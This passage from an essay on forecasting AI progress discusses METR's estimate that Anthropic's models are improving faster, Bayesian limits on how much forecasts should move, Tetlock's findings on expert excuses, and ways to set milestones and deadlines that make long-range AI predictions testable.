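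The more often METR would report such a surprise by mistake, the less it should change a forecaster's view. For example, a forecaster might have given a speed-up of this size a 4 per cent chance, and think METR would find a real one 70 per cent of the time. The forecaster should raise that 4 per cent to 23 per cent if METR would report a speed-up 10 per cent of the time when there was none, and to 59 per cent if the rate of false reports is 2 per cent.

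The estimate may have a sizeable error. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate for growth on Anthropic's index of model ability. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks widen the range to between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other labs lowers the estimate to 1.4. If 1.4 were the right figure for Anthropic and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of only 1.3. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

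Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that people were updating too quickly. He had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but later thought that more computing power for experiments had probably contributed to the acceleration, since METR had ruled out only faster growth in the power used for training. He also noted that evidence about automating AI research does not show how quickly AI would master everything else, because doing so may require data from outside the labs. That objection weakens the forecast of AGI but has little effect on the forecast of a superhuman researcher.

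Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He also thought that many people who updated in November were making up for not updating earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. In April, AI Futures Project had noted such statements by company researchers and given them little weight.

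On balance, METR's report justified an earlier date, but the size of the November change depends on one company's data and on a model that had just failed badly. The new date is also uncertain because it varies with the method used. The forecasters' median for the superhuman researcher ranged from February 2027, when they adjusted the full model to match the 1.7 figure, to mid-2028, when they extrapolated researchers' reports of their own productivity.

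A good forecast can move later and then earlier, but Bayes' rule limits how much it should move on average. If a forecaster first gives an event a probability *p* and then updates correctly until the question is settled, the squared changes in probability add up, on average, to *p(1 − p)*, which is 0.24 for a forecast of 40 per cent. Someone who goes from 40 per cent to 15 and then to 50 has already reached 0.185, and the final step to 0 or 100 per cent will add 0.25, for a total of 0.435. One such path could be bad luck, but a forecaster who often exceeds the average is probably reacting to noise.

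### When "too early to tell" protects a claim

For research published in 1998 and in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock went back to specialists in world politics after the deadlines for their forecasts had passed. Many who had been wrong said they had almost been right. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power pointed to the hardliners' coup of August 1991, which they thought had nearly succeeded. Others said the event they had predicted was still coming.

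Such excuses can be true. Quebec's separatists lost the 1995 referendum on independence by little more than one percentage point, so anyone who had predicted that Quebec would leave Canada was nearly right. Tetlock was suspicious because experts welcomed stories of near misses that supported their forecasts but rejected those that undermined a favourite theory. Experts who had been right rarely said that they had almost been wrong. The habit was strongest among those who preferred simple, settled explanations, and it let people keep most of their confidence after a failed forecast.

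Few studies show how accurate forecasts are over many years. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's earlier research declined towards chance about five years out. Luke Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019) found that most old long-range forecasts were too vague to grade or lacked probabilities, so nobody knew much about how well such forecasting works.

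Tetlock and colleagues later graded forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where specialists had no advantage even over short periods. The researchers had deliberately picked subjects that change slowly. A lab's release schedule changes much faster, so these results probably overstate how well anyone could predict it five years ahead. They still suggest checking whether forecasters can predict next year's launches before trusting their predictions for 2031.

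The record for AI is short and hard to interpret. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* credits Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg with a surprisingly good record, because their dates look better than what their contemporaries would probably have predicted. But Kurzweil and Legg had named the late 2020s, so their forecasts were still pending. Counting a pending forecast as a success is as much a mistake as counting it as a failure, as the newspapers did.

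### Milestones and deadlines fixed in advance

Forecasters can keep a long-term prediction from being judged too early or left open indefinitely by naming some earlier signs, giving each a probability, and setting a date after which the prediction counts as wrong. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* applies much of this approach to Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI", roughly a system more capable than leading experts in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for predicting anything but wishes it had made intermediate predictions too. The post describes what would have to happen along the way and counts the prediction as wrong if it hasn't come true by mid-2027.

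Sceptics also need to make predictions with deadlines. *My AI Predictions for 2027* is by a critic of *AI 2027* who had imagined gloating at Christmas 2027, then realised that this would not count without a public prediction. The critic predicts that AI research will not be fully automated by the end of 2027, which a judge could probably settle. The critic also predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by then. If METR is right about Anthropic, people could already disagree about whether AI meets that description.

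Milestones also need a single path, agreed in advance. In February 2026, AI Futures Project listed milestones it would watch that year, including whether the leading company reached a valuation of $2.5 trillion. For coding, its original model implied that AI on the scenario's schedule would complete tasks of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, with 80 per cent success. Its newer model, set to the same schedule, implied tasks of about a year. A result of three months would be well ahead of the first path and well behind the second, so anyone who chose the path after seeing the result could decide whether progress counted as ahead of schedule or behind it.

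After a missed milestone, forecasters should partially update their long-term predictions, some more than others. Test scores in 2025 came in below forecasts, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a group should not change their views much as a result. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores, so some of them have more reason to reconsider. But a low score is hardly evidence for or against the view of someone who expects AGI to take longer because they think test scores are a poor measure of real ability.

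An escape clause can still make a forecast untestable. The November forecast for a superhuman researcher holds only if there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown". The condition is reasonable, since several labs were discussing a slowdown, but the forecasters would need to say in advance what qualifies. An agreement among all the leading labs to halt training for six months would qualify, but OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning presumably would not.

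The competition claim can have milestones within a single year. A forecaster who starts at 60 per cent does not have to wait for all six cases in the 2027 release prediction. With the same chances of a quick launch as before (70 per cent if the claim is true, 40 if it is false), their confidence after the first three should be:

| Quick launches in the first three cases | Confidence in the competition claim |
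|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 89% |

The year's final result would replace this interim figure. If fewer than four of the six launches are quick, confidence would fall to 32 per cent. After that failure in 2027, a second failed prediction in 2028 would lower it to 13 per cent, and a success would bring it back to 66 per cent.

The deadline could be worded as follows: "If the release prediction fails in both 2027 and 2028, the claim that labs launch sooner after losing the lead will count as failed on 31 December 2028. If either year has fewer than six cases, the deadline will move, once only, to 31 December 2029, and the claim will be judged on the first two years with at least six. If there have not been two such years by then, the claim will count as untested." Two failures in a row have a 7 per cent chance if competition speeds up launches as assumed, and a 67 per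 cent chance if it doesn't. After the deadline, supporters of the claim could still propose a new version, for instance that labs now respond within 120 days, but it would need its own test, and evidence for the old version would not count towards it.

The claim's second half, that labs accept more risk, will take longer to test if the evidence is a lab breaking its own safety rules. If the earlier figures are treated as yearly chances of a breach (30 per cent if the claim is true and 5 per cent if it is false), one year without a breach would lower confidence from 60 per cent to about 53. Three such years would lower it to 38. A forecaster who wants an answer sooner would have to track something that can be observed more often, such as how many days outside testers get with each new model.
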